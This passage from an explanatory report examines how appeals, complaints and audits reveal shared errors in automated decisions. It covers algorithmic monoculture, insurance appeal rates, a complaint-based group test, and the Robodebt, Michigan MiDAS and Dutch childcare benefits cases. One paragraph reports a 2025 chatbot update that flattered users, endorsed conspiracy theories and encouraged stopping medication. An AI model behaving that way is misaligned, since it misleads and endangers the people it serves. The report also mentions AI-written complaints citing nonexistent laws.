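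In another version, 60 applicants competed for 30 jobs. Those hired got jobs they liked better when every firm used the same LLM, because the firms all wanted the same people, who could then choose among them. Sending 30 applications instead of one made an applicant only about twice as likely to find work, compared with seven times as likely when firms' preferences were random. This smaller advantage helps people who lack the time to apply widely. *Correlation of Rankings in Matching Markets* (2025) similarly finds that correlated rankings make the overall outcome more efficient, but may increase inequality if the correlation is stronger for one group than for another.

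The critics' argument is convincing when the number of jobs is fixed. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* accepts that variety gets more people hired if every firm takes everyone above a fixed score, but replies that this amounts to assuming more jobs. The argument is much less convincing for loans, because a lender can usually approve everyone who meets its standard. In the earlier example, three lenders shut out 200 good borrowers when they made the same errors and eight when their errors were unrelated.

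However, lenders might become stricter if they use different models. If each lender wrongly approves 10% of people who will not repay, such a person has a 27% chance of getting a loan by trying three lenders with unrelated models, compared with 10% if the lenders share a model. Stricter lending would cancel some of the advantage that different models give to good borrowers. This rarely applies to state benefits, because a person who is refused has no other agency to try.

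The critics also argue that monoculture doesn't necessarily make a whole social group more likely to miss out. If every available algorithm puts some group at the bottom, but not always the same group, using a variety of algorithms protects people. If no algorithm is that biased, variety can still exclude a group by accident. The results on age suggest that variety may help less than this, because different models are biased against the same group. The critics also point out that a shared algorithm makes discrimination easier to find and remove, because everyone's result comes from one ranking.

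The researchers find the objection about learning most persuasive. In their simulation, people chose between two options and always took the one with the better record so far, so they could permanently abandon a good option after an unlucky start. When several groups kept separate records, they more often gathered enough evidence between them to identify the better option. In lending, if every firm uses a model that underrates some group, nobody lends to its members or finds out that they would have repaid. Approving some applicants below the pass mark at random would reveal the mistake, but firms that share a supplier would each prefer the others to take the losses.

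### What separate training can achieve

Firms could also try to keep their models from making the same errors by training them separately. Cohen and colleagues' theorems concern yes-or-no decisions by models trained on a random sample of the population. If that sample leaves out a group, more data can fill the gap, but retraining on the same sample cannot. For a group that makes up one in a thousand people, each additional 2,300 people or so in the sample make the group ten times less likely to be missing altogether.

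Cohen and colleagues prove how much retraining on the same data helps when failures come from randomness in the training. Their proof assumes that if the random seed stays fixed, training on a new sample rarely changes the decision about a given person. Let *ρ* be the chance that it does change, and *q* the chance that a single model gets that person wrong, which must be below one half. Then for at least a 1 − √*ρ* fraction of possible samples, the chance that *k* models trained on the same sample with different seeds all get the person wrong is at most (2*q* + √*ρ*)*ᵏ*.

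With *q* at 5%, *ρ* at 1% and three firms, this limit is 0.8%, and it holds for at least nine samples in ten. Three models trained on independent samples would all fail the person only 0.0125% of the time, or once in 8,000.

A method this consistent also needs a great deal of data. When only a few firms are involved, Cohen and colleagues consider it more practical to divide the data and train each firm's model on a different part. Each model is then trained on fewer cases and may be less accurate. Even so, two models trained on separate halves of the data can, on average, both get the same case wrong less often than a single model trained on all the data makes a mistake. The proof assumes that the models could learn a rule that gets every case right, which is unrealistic for loans or jobs.

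Dividing the data also cannot supply records that are missing from all of it. If every lender used to refuse certain good borrowers, a credit database split into three parts would have no repayment records for them in any part.

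## Whether complaints reveal a shared error

Rights of appeal and ombudsmen can expose a shared error only if enough of the people it wrongs complain and somebody connects their cases. American health insurance has unusually good figures on how many people appeal a refusal, because federal rules require many insurers to report both refusals and appeals. Software is only one cause of these refusals, but the figures show how people respond when a large organisation turns them down by letter.

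### Who appeals against health insurers

Insurers on HealthCare.gov, the federal marketplace, denied about 85 million claims from doctors and hospitals in their networks in 2024, according to *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026) by KFF, a health policy research group. Patients appealed at least 262,982 of these denials, or about 0.3%, and insurers upheld roughly two-thirds of those appealed. Patients who lose an appeal may be able to request an independent review, but they did so in only about 4% of these cases. In a 2023 survey, 40% of insured people believed they had a right to an independent review.

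Appeals are more common in Medicare Advantage, the private version of the public insurance scheme for older Americans. These plans often require approval before treatment. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) reports that insurers fully or partly refused 4.1 million requests in 2024. Patients and their doctors appealed 11.5% of these refusals, and insurers at least partly reversed 80.7% of the decisions they reconsidered.

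The two appeal rates differ partly because they cover different kinds of refusal. The marketplace figures cover bills for treatment that patients have already received, and a quarter of the recorded reasons for refusal are administrative, such as a duplicate or late claim. Few patients would appeal over a duplicate bill. A Medicare Advantage patient may still be waiting for a scan or a hospital bed, and their doctor has a reason to help them appeal.

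People report a much higher rate of appeals. In the Commonwealth Fund's *How Health Insurance Coverage Denials Affect Americans*, about half of privately insured adults whose household had been denied coverage in the past year said they had challenged the denial. This is compatible with the 0.3% because the survey asked about care that a doctor had recommended, which people tend to remember, while insurers count every claim. Some people may also count a complaint by phone as an appeal. Many of those who did nothing thought an appeal would make no difference, doubted they had the right to one or did not know whom to contact.

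The University of Massachusetts Amherst's *Low-income Patients Experience Greatest Financial Burden from Health Insurance Claim Denials* (2025) summarises a study of 51,299 refused claims from 2017 to 2019. The study found that households with incomes below $50,000 were less likely to have a refusal contested and less likely to win. Minority patients also contested less often, but won more often when they did, perhaps because some of them challenged only the most obvious mistakes. The researchers could not tell whether the patient or the doctor's office had started each challenge. *Rationing by Inconvenience* reports that patients who underestimated the chance of winning were less likely to appeal.

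An error may be hard to find from complaints because people who contest refusals less often may also receive more of them. *Social Determinants of Health and Insurance Claim Denials for Preventive Care* found that insurers refused 2.11% of preventive care claims for households with incomes under $30,000, compared with 1.02% for those with at least $100,000. If the poorer households contested refusals half as often as the richer ones, the two groups would produce almost the same number of complaints per claim, and an insurer that looked only at complaints would think it was refusing both groups' claims at similar rates.

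### What a success rate leaves out

The Lokken claimants' *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) mistakenly treats the alleged 90% success rate of patients' appeals as nH Predict's error rate. Its 0.2% appeal rate is also doubtful. That figure matches a KFF estimate for 2021, quoted by Healthcare Dive, that probably describes marketplace plans, because the appeal rate in Medicare Advantage was much higher, rising from 7.5% in 2019 to 11.5% in 2024.

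When few people appeal, a high success rate is compatible with almost any overall error rate. Of every 1,000 Medicare Advantage refusals in 2024, patients appealed about 115 and won 93. Nobody reconsidered the other 885. Even if every appeal was decided correctly, the insurers' error rate could have been anywhere from about 9%, if those 885 refusals were all correct, to about 98%, if they were all wrong.

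A random sample can settle whether complaints reveal a shared error, because it includes people who never appealed. *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns*, from the US health department's inspector general, describes a review of 250 refusals that 15 large insurers issued in one week of June 2019. The reviewers estimated that 13% of refused requests met Medicare's coverage rules. In the same year, insurers reversed more than 80% of the refusals that people appealed.

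Of 1,000 refusals in 2019, about 75 led to appeals, and at least 60 of those succeeded. The sample implies that about 130 of the 1,000 refusals were wrong. If the 60 successful appeals were all among them, another 70 wrong refusals went uncorrected, more than half the total. Those 70 made up only about 7% of the remaining refusals, so people had been quite good at choosing which decisions to appeal. These estimates are rough, partly because some appeals succeed when a doctor sends a missing document, and the first refusal may have been reasonable on the evidence the insurer had.

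The inspector general's review also covered refusals to pay for treatment already given, and found that 18% of them were wrong. Most of the wrong refusals resulted from staff mistakes or faults in processing systems, including systems that insurers had not programmed or updated correctly. Such a system fault can affect every similar claim, and the review's sample could reveal it even if no one had appealed.

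Appeals can still give a warning. HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* examined requests for admission to skilled nursing facilities in June 2024. Nineteen insurers refused 12% of these requests, patients and their doctors appealed 18% of the refusals, and insurers reversed 95% of those appealed. Insurers thus reversed about 17% of all refusals, which is too many to ignore even if every unappealed refusal was correct.

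One contractor, naviHealth, the UnitedHealth subsidiary behind nH Predict, had handled half of the requests. It refused 14%, compared with 11% for insurers that did the work themselves, and insurers reversed 97% of the naviHealth refusals that patients appealed. The inspector general questioned the insurers' training and oversight of contractors, but did not establish that software was to blame. Still, the finding gives investigators a reason to look for a shared cause at naviHealth, which no single successful appeal could have done.

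Medicare's routine statistics could not have revealed this pattern, because they don't record the type of care or the contractor. The inspector general wants the agency that runs Medicare to collect both regularly. Without these details, a regulator may receive thousands of appeals with a common cause and see only a high success rate.

Changes in the success rate are hard to interpret too. In New York, the share of appeals that overturned a refusal rose from 38% in 2019 to almost 53% in 2025, according to Healthcare Dive's report on a JAMA study of about 51,000 cases. Insurers may have refused more valid claims, or patients and doctors may have become better at choosing and presenting their cases. The ombudsman's uphold rates are ambiguous in the same way because they also cover only people who complained.

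### Testing which groups complain most

Complaints may be better at showing which people a system harms most. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) proposes comparing a group's share of reports with its share of all the people the system makes decisions about. If a group makes up 10% of loan applicants but sends 25% of the reports, its members may be wrongly refused more often, or they may just be more likely to report wrongful refusals.

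The test has a number for each possibility. The first, *β*, is how over-represented a group must be before the test raises an alarm. With *β* set at 1.75, the test looks for evidence that a group with 10% of the applicants is sending more than 17.5% of the reports. The second, *b*, limits how much of this over-representation could come from readiness to report. The group's ratio of reports to harmed members must be no more than *b* times the same ratio for the whole population. Reports from people who suffered no harm count too, so *b* also has to allow for a group that sends more mistaken reports.

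A group's over-representation is its *relative risk* (its rate of harm divided by the average rate) multiplied by its relative readiness to report. If the over-representation is at least *β* and the relative readiness to report is at most *b*, the relative risk must be at least *β*/*b*. In the paper's example, *β* is 1.75 and *b* is 1.25, so the relative risk is at least 1.75/1.25 = 1.4, which means the group suffers harm at least 40% more often than average.

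The weakest part of the method is that the test's administrator has to assume *b* or estimate it from other evidence, because the reports don't show how many people were harmed but didn't complain. If *b* is really 2, the same alarm guarantees only that the relative risk is at least 0.875, so the group could be treated better than average.

The test runs again each time a report arrives, to raise an alarm as early as possible. Repeating an ordinary statistical test like this would eventually produce a false alarm by chance. One of Dai and colleagues' solutions works like a series of bets. For each group, the test starts with an imaginary £1 and stakes some of it on the next report coming from that group. The odds are set so that the pot will not grow on average unless the group is over-represented by more than *β*.

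If a group is not over-represented among the reports, the chance that the pot ever reaches £290 is at most one in 290. With 29 groups, setting the alarm at £290 therefore keeps the chance of any false alarm to at most one in ten, however long the test runs. A false alarm here is one raised for a group that was not over-represented. The bets do not test whether the reports were true.

Dai and colleagues first applied the test to American reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after Covid-19 vaccination. They divided people into 29 groups by age and sex and processed the reports in the order they arrived. With *β* at 2, the betting version flagged men aged 18 to 29 after 61 reports, on 23 March 2021, and boys aged 12 to 17 after 241 reports, on 8 May. The test might have found the pattern before later studies confirmed that young men faced the greatest risk, but it had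 the advantage that doctors' case reports had already suggested looking for myocarditis.

The mortgage experiment was harder and more artificial. It used 2019 records of about 183,000 people whom three large American lenders had refused, divided into 115 groups by race, sex and age. A refusal counted as harmful if the applicant had a healthy ratio of debt to income. Nobody had sent reports, so the researchers simulated them in three ways. In the first version, 90% of refused applicants with healthy ratios reported, but only 10% of those with the worst ratios did. In the second, everyone reported. In the third, people with the worst ratios were the most likely to report.

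With *β* at 1.2, the betting version raised its first alarm after an average of 403 to 638 reports, depending on who reported. The first groups it flagged actually suffered the harm 65% to 70% more often than average. With *β* at 1.8, it needed between 4,629 and 16,425 reports.

Real applicants would probably report much less often than the simulated ones. If only 1% of the 183,000 reported, there would be 1,830 reports. In the version where everyone was equally likely to report, the test needed an average of 1,073 reports with *β* at 1.4 and 2,714 with *β* at 1.6. The test might therefore still detect a moderate over-representation at a low reporting rate, but the lender's customers would have to wait longer, and a smaller lender might never receive enough reports.

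The mortgage results also show how hard it is to choose *b*. Even when everyone reported, one group had 2.3 times the average number of reports per harmed person, because many of its members with unhealthy debt ratios reported as well. With *b* at 2.3, an alarm at 1.8 would guarantee only that the relative risk was at least 0.78. The groups that the betting version flagged first had an average relative risk of 1.89. An administrator with only the reports could not check this, because it requires the complete lending records that the researchers had.

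The test can also make the opposite mistake and miss a group that is harmed more than average. If lenders wrongly refuse a group's members twice as often as average, but those members report half as readily, the group's share of reports will match its share of the population. The test will raise no alarm, so the formula produces no false claim, but the harm goes undetected. The health insurance studies suggest that poorer people are likely to be in this position.

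### When everyone is equally affected

The test cannot detect a fault that affects every group equally. Suppose software wrongly refuses 5% of a million applicants, with the same error rate in every group, and 1% of those 50,000 people report it. A group with 10% of the applicants will send about 50 of the 500 reports, or 10%, so nothing will look unusual. Collecting more reports does not help, because the group's share stays the same. Even if the error rate rises to 20%, the group will send about 200 of 2,000 reports, which is still 10%.

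Counting the reports could reveal the fault. Suppose an earlier version of the software wrongly refused 2% of a million applicants a year, and 1% of those wrongly refused reported it. That would be 200 reports a year, or about 17 a month. The new version, with its 5% error rate, would produce about 42 a month. A monthly total of 17 typically varies by only about four by chance, so the increase would be obvious within the first month or two.

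*Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) explains that American regulators already use baselines of this kind for vaccines. The regulators look for a side effect that people report unusually often after a particular vaccine. Identifying the group most at risk, such as young men, is a separate task, and a reporting system for automated decisions would need to do both.

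Doing the same for a lender would require the number of decisions in each period, the number of reports about each kind of decision and the date of every software change. The number of decisions is essential because twice as many applicants will produce twice as many reports even if the software stays the same. The comparison also assumes that people have remained equally willing to report, which is hard to check. PPI complaints showed how much an advertising campaign can change that willingness.

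A staged release would avoid much of this problem. The lender could randomly assign half its applicants to the new version and half to the old one, give both halves the same information about how to complain, and compare the number of complaints from each. News coverage or advertising should affect both halves about equally. But if the fault has existed since the first version, neither a staged release nor an earlier baseline will reveal it. The lender would then need to check a random sample of decisions, as in the monitoring routine described earlier.

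A fault is also harder to detect when it affects a group that nobody has thought to define. South Africa's bank check wronged people who had received someone else's money, but a form that records age, race and sex would not identify them. The test by Dai, Gradu and colleagues can examine only groups that the reports record and whose share of the population is known. Applicants' own descriptions would be more useful here, since investigators could learn which group to look for from several mentions of a relative's deposit.

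### Designing a reporting system

Dai, Raji and colleagues call their proposal *aggregated individual reporting*. People report their experiences with a particular system, the administrator combines the reports over time, and certain results lead to action. Dai and colleagues contrast this with the complaint database of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, an American regulator. The bureau passes each complaint to the firm, which must respond. Researchers have found wider problems by analysing the complaints together, but Dai and colleagues know of no resulting enforcement or new law. The database may have had more influence than this suggests, since outsiders can't always tell what prompted an investigation. Still, answering complaints one at a time isn't enough to find a shared fault.

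Users can sometimes find a shared error quickly, as they did after an update to ChatGPT in April 2025. People complained online that the chatbot had become excessively agreeable, endorsed conspiracy theories and encouraged users to stop taking medication. OpenAI withdrew the update about a week after the complaints began. Comparing groups would have helped little because the fault affected users in general, but people could see it in the replies and share striking examples. A refused borrower has only a letter, and such letters are unlikely to spread widely online, even when a thousand people receive them.

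Who collects the reports affects what happens to them. A company collecting reports about its own system knows when it changed the software and can reverse the change, but it can also ignore the results or keep them private. An organisation that uses another company's system, such as a hospital with an AI note-taking tool, can change how its staff use the system and press the supplier to fix it. An independent charity has more freedom to publish, but may lack long-term funding and information about the system.

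A regulator or an ombudsman seems the best choice to collect complaints about automated loan or insurance decisions. It could require every deployer to disclose how many decisions its system makes and when the software changed. It could also combine reports about a model that several firms rent. If people filed ten reports about each of 20 lenders using the same model, no lender would have strong evidence of a problem, but the regulator would have 200 reports about that model.

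The form should be easy to find and quick to complete. Dai and colleagues suggest offering it after each interaction with the system. For a loan, this could mean a link in the refusal letter. The link could include a reference number for the decision record, so the applicant would not need to know which software the lender had used. She could then describe in her own words what she thinks went wrong. Any questions about her age or ethnicity should come with an explanation, since some applicants may otherwise suspect that the answers will affect the decision.

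Organised groups could try to manipulate the results, as people do when they flood a product with bad reviews. Requiring a reference number would make this harder, because each report would have to match a real decision. The administrator should also check a random selection of reports against the records. If only 20 of 200 checked reports describe a real error, the administrator should give less weight to a rise in the number of reports. To learn about people who stay silent, it would have to check some decisions that nobody reported.

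The body that collects complaints should decide in advance what will trigger an investigation and who will carry it out. Dai and colleagues treat acting on reports as part of the reporting system, because reports can otherwise sit in a database indefinitely. The ombudsman's board had identified a systemic problem with PPI in 2008, and the delay came after that.

### The ombudsman's few complaints about AI

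The Financial Ombudsman Service has received very few complaints about firms' use of AI. This could mean that there has been little harm or that customers haven't noticed it. The count is poor evidence for either explanation, because it depends on customers knowing that AI was involved. If a model wrongly refuses someone a loan and she complains, her complaint will probably be about the refusal. Unless she or the caseworker discovers the model, her case will look like any other complaint about lending. The count could also be low because people rarely complain. If a model wrongly refused 50,000 borrowers and 0.3% of them complained, as in the American marketplace, there would be 150 complaints. Spread over a year and ten lenders, that is little more than one a month for each lender.

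Customers' inability to see whether AI was used therefore seems enough to explain the low number, whether or not the harm is large. The ombudsman could randomly sample a few hundred recent complaints about refused loans and insurance claims and ask the firms whether a model influenced each decision. If many involved models, the official count would be too low. If the ombudsman upheld complaints about those decisions much more often than complaints about the others, that would be a reason to examine the models, though it would not measure their error rates.

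The Financial Ombudsman Service has asked for some of the information this would require. In its evidence to the Mills Review, it urged the FCA to make firms explain to the ombudsman and the customer how AI had contributed to an outcome. It also wanted clearer expectations about record-keeping, ways of reaching a human, and disputes in which a customer's AI agent had dealt directly with a firm's chatbot. The most useful record for finding shared errors would be the model's name and version, because two complaints against different lenders may have nothing else in common.

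### Complaints written with AI

Customers are also using AI to write to the ombudsman. From an early analysis of a small sample, the ombudsman estimates that AI may have contributed to up to 35% of responses to its initial assessments. These responses come from people whose cases it is already investigating, so the figure doesn't show that AI has encouraged complaints from people who would otherwise have stayed silent, which would be the most valuable way for AI to help find errors.

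AI tools could plausibly make complaints more representative of everyone affected if they make appeals easier for people who lack time or confidence. The ombudsman says AI can help people organise a complaint, overcome a language barrier or express themselves in writing, and that vulnerable customers may find this especially useful. KFF likewise expects AI tools to help American patients appeal. But if younger or better-off customers use the tools more, complaints could become even less representative.

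The ombudsman has also received long, incoherent submissions that cite laws and earlier decisions that do not exist. In some types of case, heavy use of AI has made people more entrenched in their positions and more likely to ask for a final decision. Professional representatives, who may take up to 30% of a customer's compensation, have sent replies of about 200 pages to provisional decisions of six to eight pages. Caseworkers have to check all this, which leaves them less time for other customers. Firms report similar problems but say their operations have not yet been significantly affected.

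AI can create misleading patterns in complaints even when the complaints are accurate. If thousands of customers use the same chatbot to write their complaints, it may describe different problems in similar language, and software that groups complaints by wording could group them as if they shared a fault. AI could also change how many people complain. In the earlier example, if AI made people twice as likely to report, the annual total would rise from 200 to 400 without any change in the lender's software. The test that compares groups has a similar problem if some groups use AI more than others, because *b* would have to be larger.

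Analysts can partly account for the effects of AI writing tools and publicity by comparing complaints about a newly changed system with complaints about decisions the change did not affect. If both have doubled, the tools or publicity are a likelier cause than the new software. It would also help to record the main facts in separate fields, such as the decision date, product type and disputed information, and search for patterns there instead of in the letter. Customers could still use AI to write the letter, but its length and style would have less influence on the results.

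Firms also use AI to sort complaints and direct them to staff. The ombudsman accepts that this can speed up replies but warns that a rigid or opaque system may filter out unusual cases. It wants firms to show that vulnerable customers still get help. A system trained on old complaints may also spread the first reports of an unfamiliar error across several existing categories, so that no team sees enough of them to suspect a common cause. Firms could guard against this by having someone read a random sample of complaints before the software sorts them.

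## How faulty automated government decisions came to light

Governments have left a fuller record of computer errors than banks or employers have, because judges, auditors and parliamentary inquiries can make officials explain in public what went wrong. Four of the best-documented cases are Australia's Robodebt scheme, Michigan's fraud findings against unemployed people, the Dutch childcare benefits affair and the British tax authority's suspension of child benefit in 2025.

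Most of these systems used fixed rules or matched one database against another. Only the Dutch authorities used a model that learned from past cases. The lessons that apply to AI mainly concern people and institutions, including whether those affected understood the letter they received and what officials did after losing an appeal. A learned model's rules are harder to read than Robodebt's, so these cases probably understate how hard AI errors will be to find.

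### Robodebt

Australians on benefits who do casual or part-time work report their income every fortnight, because each payment depends on that fortnight's earnings. Between July 2015 and November 2019, the government checked these reports by *income averaging*. It took a person's earnings from tax records, spread them evenly over the period of employment, and compared the result with what the person had reported. If the figures differed, the person had to explain why. Anyone who did not reply, or whose evidence did not satisfy the department, owed a debt.

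Suppose a student earns A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and truthfully reports no income during 13 fortnights on benefits. If her employer recorded the A$13,000 against the whole year, her average is A$500 a fortnight. If her benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100 a fortnight, the system calculates that she received A$200 too much each fortnight and bills her for A$2,600, although she owes nothing.

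The department also added a 10% fee, assuming the recipient was at fault, according to a 2024 speech by Kyrou, the judge who headed the tribunal that heard Robodebt appeals (*Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration*). Before Robodebt, officials had checked the most likely overpayments by hand and often contacted the employer. The scheme left this work to recipients, many of whom struggled to find payslips from jobs they had left years earlier.

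The Australian government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763bn from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751m from 381,000 of them, according to Murphy (2021), who approved the class action's first settlement in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)*. The government later established from payslips that some of these people had received too much in welfare payments. The original debts still had no legal basis, because their average income could not prove an overpayment.

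Officials had reason to know this before the scheme began, because government lawyers advised in late 2014 that averaging did not fit the legislation. The proposal that went to Cabinet in 2015 did not mention averaging and falsely stated that the method of assessing income would stay the same. Beach (2026), in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, the judgment approving the second settlement, quotes these findings from the Royal Commission, a public inquiry that reported in 2023.

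### Why winning appeals did not stop it

Recipients could appeal to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, and many won. Between 2016 and 2022, the tribunal questioned averaging in 431 first-stage decisions and accepted it in about 114, so averaging failed in almost four out of five. Murphy counted about 29 decisions against it by the end of May 2017, two and a half years before the government abandoned averaging.

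Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal, made one of these decisions in March 2017. He asked the department to answer specific legal questions and invited it to the hearing. It did not attend, and its written submissions left two of his questions unanswered. Carney ruled that averaging income could not establish a debt. The department's lawyers found no grounds to challenge his ruling, but the department continued averaging other people's incomes.

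The tribunal's procedures made this easy. Each decision settled only one person's debt. The tribunal held first-stage hearings in private and did not publish the decisions, so later applicants could not find them. Only the department received every decision. Its duty to litigate fairly required it to tell the tribunal about earlier defeats, but it did not.

The tribunal usually published its second-stage decisions, but an applicant who had won at the first stage had no reason to appeal. That left only the department to appeal, and it never did. In May 2018 an internal recommendation advised against appealing because an appeal would put averaging "squarely into the public arena".

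Accepting defeat also cost the government little. The average debt was about A$4,100, so 431 losses came to roughly A$1.8m, or 0.1% of the A$1.763bn it was claiming. One published ruling could have put the whole amount at risk. A private insurer that quietly pays the few people who appeal has the same incentive, so a high success rate on appeal can continue for years without any change to the system.

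Some officials may not have known about the rulings. The manager of the department's appeals branch told the Royal Commission that she had not read Carney's decision, and that her branch of 400 people could not read all 13,000 tribunal decisions a year, according to The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023). That is about 33 decisions per employee. Even if most of the staff had other work, a small team could have read the decisions on averaging. The head of the department, who had a legal duty to take account of relevant tribunal decisions, never received them.

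The *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) recommended that the department bring significant rulings to senior officials' attention and that the tribunal publish them. A new tribunal replaced the old one in October 2024. Its president must tell ministers about systemic problems found in its cases, and the tribunal must publish decisions with significant legal or policy implications. It can also compel an agency to attend, and can refer important questions to a senior panel whose decisions most other members must consider.

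Kyrou thinks that the new tribunal would have acted on Robodebt by March 2017. This is plausible, since Carney set out the whole problem that month. But Kyrou acknowledges that the department could have avoided a ruling from the senior panel by offering to settle. The reforms also depend on somebody appealing. The 545 decisions on averaging amount to about one for every 800 people with an unlawful debt, and a fault that is harder to recognise might lead to far fewer decisions.

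Agencies can still disagree with the tribunal. In August 2024 the tribunal cast doubt on how the social services department was recalculating debts affected by a different practice, income apportionment. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Learning from merits review* (2024) records that the department announced that October that it would review these debts according to its own reading of the law. This time the department made its position public, so other people with the same kind of debt could find out about the disagreement.

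The Royal Commission also wanted agencies to publish the rules and algorithms behind automated decisions. Publishing them would have exposed Robodebt quickly, because anyone with uneven earnings could have seen the flaw in the arithmetic. Publishing the code of a machine-learning model would reveal much less, so the Commission's proposal for a body to audit automated decisions is more useful for AI.

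### How Robodebt ended

By early 2017 the scheme was notorious, but newspaper stories and complaints did not stop it. The Royal Commission concluded that the scheme's unfairness and probable illegality were apparent by then, and that the minister responsible used information about benefit recipients in the media to discourage criticism.

Victoria Legal Aid, a publicly funded legal service, took the question to the Federal Court instead. Its first test case ended without a ruling because the department recalculated the claimant's debt and dropped it. In the second, Deanna Amato continued her case after getting her money back. The government conceded in November 2019 that her debt was invalid, more than four years after the scheme began.

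The class action began that same month. The government later promised to refund everything it had collected and agreed to pay a further A$112m, including legal costs, mostly to compensate people for the time it had held their money. Murphy approved the settlement in 2021 and saw little evidence that ministers or senior officials had actually known the scheme was unlawful. The Royal Commission then published thousands of documents, many of which the claimants had never received, despite the court's power to order disclosure.

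Lawyers used the new evidence to allege that officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had not cared. In June 2026 Beach set aside the approval of the first settlement and approved a second settlement, worth up to A$548.5m on top of the A$112m. It provides A$475m for compensation, including A$35m for the litigation funder. *Robodebt class action funder goes to appeals court over payout* (Caulfield, 2026) reported that the funder had appealed.

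People who had repaid an unlawful debt can choose A$1,750 without proving any loss. Most others with such a debt can get A$1,000 if they show that it harmed them, and anyone eligible can ask for an individual assessment instead. All had to register, and about 125,000 did, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026). The first settlement had compensated about 394,000 people without asking them to register. Notices went out by post, email or text message, but many of those affected were poor or had reason to distrust a letter about Robodebt.

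The lawyers expected to make the fixed payments between October 2026 and March 2027 and to start paying individually assessed claims in mid-2028, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. On that schedule, some people would receive their last payment 13 years after the scheme began.

SBS News puts the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4bn, which matches the sum of the two settlements and the A$1.763bn in cancelled debts. But the government never collected about A$1bn of those debts, and the A$751m it promised to refund was the recipients' own money.

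### Michigan's fraud findings

Michigan had made a similar mistake two years before Robodebt. In October 2013 its unemployment agency began using MiDAS, a system that compared claimants' reports with employers' records and treated mismatches as possible fraud. It sometimes spread three months' earnings evenly over every week, much as Robodebt did with longer periods. MiDAS then sent the claimant a questionnaire, often to an online account they had stopped using. If nobody answered, it could determine that the claimant had committed fraud, which carried a penalty of up to four times the disputed benefit. The state collected the money from wages and tax refunds.

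MiDAS wrongly accused about 40,000 people between 2013 and 2015 and had an error rate of up to 93%, according to the University of Michigan's Ford School (2024). The 93% figure came from the agency's first review, which covered about 22,000 findings. A fuller review in 2017 found error rates of 85% for about 40,000 findings that MiDAS made alone and 44% for 22,600 findings in which staff took part. These rates imply about 44,000 false findings in total.

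People who appealed fraud accusations usually won. Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) reports that appeals confirmed fraud in only 8% of cases. It adds that the agency failed to notify people properly in 2014, so many could not appeal in time. Some first learned of the accusation when the state took their tax refund.

Michigan later reviewed the software's findings, including those that people had not appealed, and the overall error rate was almost as high as the rate among appealed findings. In Medicare Advantage, by contrast, most appeals succeeded even though most refusals overall were correct.

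The United Auto Workers union and several claimants sued in federal court in April 2015. That August, the state stopped using software alone to make fraud findings, and an audit and the agency's own reviews followed. By 2017 the state had refunded about $21m. Until 2022, it disputed whether it had to pay damages in a separate class action that also began in 2015. The Michigan Supreme Court ruled against the state that year, as Michigan Public (2022) reported. The state then agreed to pay $20m, according to the Michigan Attorney General's *Settlement of civil rights class action alleging false accusations of unemployment fraud* (2022).

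Only people whose money the state first took on or after 9 March 2015 could share in the settlement, because state law required claimants to give notice within six months of the harm and the suit was filed that September. About 8,100 people were eligible, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database, so the average share is roughly $2,500 before legal fees. Someone whose wages the state took in 2014 could get a refund but no damages, even though the agency's poor notices had made it harder to discover the error in time.

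### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

Dutch parents receive childcare benefit in advance and must later show that they were entitled to it. After a highly publicised fraud by a foreign gang in 2013, the tax authority, which pays the benefit, searched more aggressively for cheats. It used a *risk classification model* that learned from earlier cases and gave each application a score. Staff examined the applications with the highest scores but, according to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), were not told why the scores were high. In 2020 the Dutch data protection authority found that it was unlawful for the model to use Dutch nationality as an indicator.

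The score only selected people for examination. The worst financial harm came from an "all or nothing" rule, under which a parent who could not document a small part of the family's own contribution had to repay the whole year's benefit. A family that had received €12,000 and could not account for €400 might owe all €12,000. Officials often regarded such families as fraudsters and so refused them an affordable repayment plan, and some parents lost their homes.

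Nobody can say how many of the victims the model selected, because officials also chose cases in other ways and applied the harsh rule to those too. This makes the affair poor evidence of how often learned models go wrong, but much better evidence that even a modest bias in choosing whom to investigate can do great harm when the investigation is unfair.

Appeals usually failed because the highest Dutch administrative court, the Council of State, accepted the all-or-nothing rule. The court had the authority to correct the rule but changed its position only in October 2019, and later acknowledged that it had kept to the strict interpretation for too long. In the Robodebt case, by contrast, the Australian tribunal recognised the fault but could not stop it.

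The first group to attract attention was more than 200 families who used the same childcare agency and lost their benefits in 2014. They shared a lawyer, who could see that the tax authority was treating them alike. In 2017 the National Ombudsman found that the authority had treated them unfairly and recommended compensation. A senior lawyer at the authority had given similar advice in a memo that March, but her superiors did not follow it, and Parliament did not see the memo until 2020.

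Two members of parliament and journalists at RTL Nieuws and *Trouw* kept asking questions, and in June 2019 the responsible minister admitted that the authority had wronged these families. A parliamentary committee called the wider affair an unprecedented injustice in December 2020, and the Dutch government resigned the next month.

The government promised at least €30,000 to each parent it recognised as a victim. Almost 70,000 parents applied, and by 2025 it had recognised more than 40,000, so the basic payments alone would total at least €1.2bn. Many were still waiting for an assessment of larger losses. Officials had to reconstruct what each family had received, repaid and lost over several years, often from incomplete files.

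### Child benefit and travel data

HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the British tax authority, pays child benefit to about 6.9 million families. People who move abroad generally lose the benefit, but some do not tell HMRC they have left. In 2024 HMRC tried matching its records against Home Office data on air travel to find parents who had apparently left Britain and not returned.

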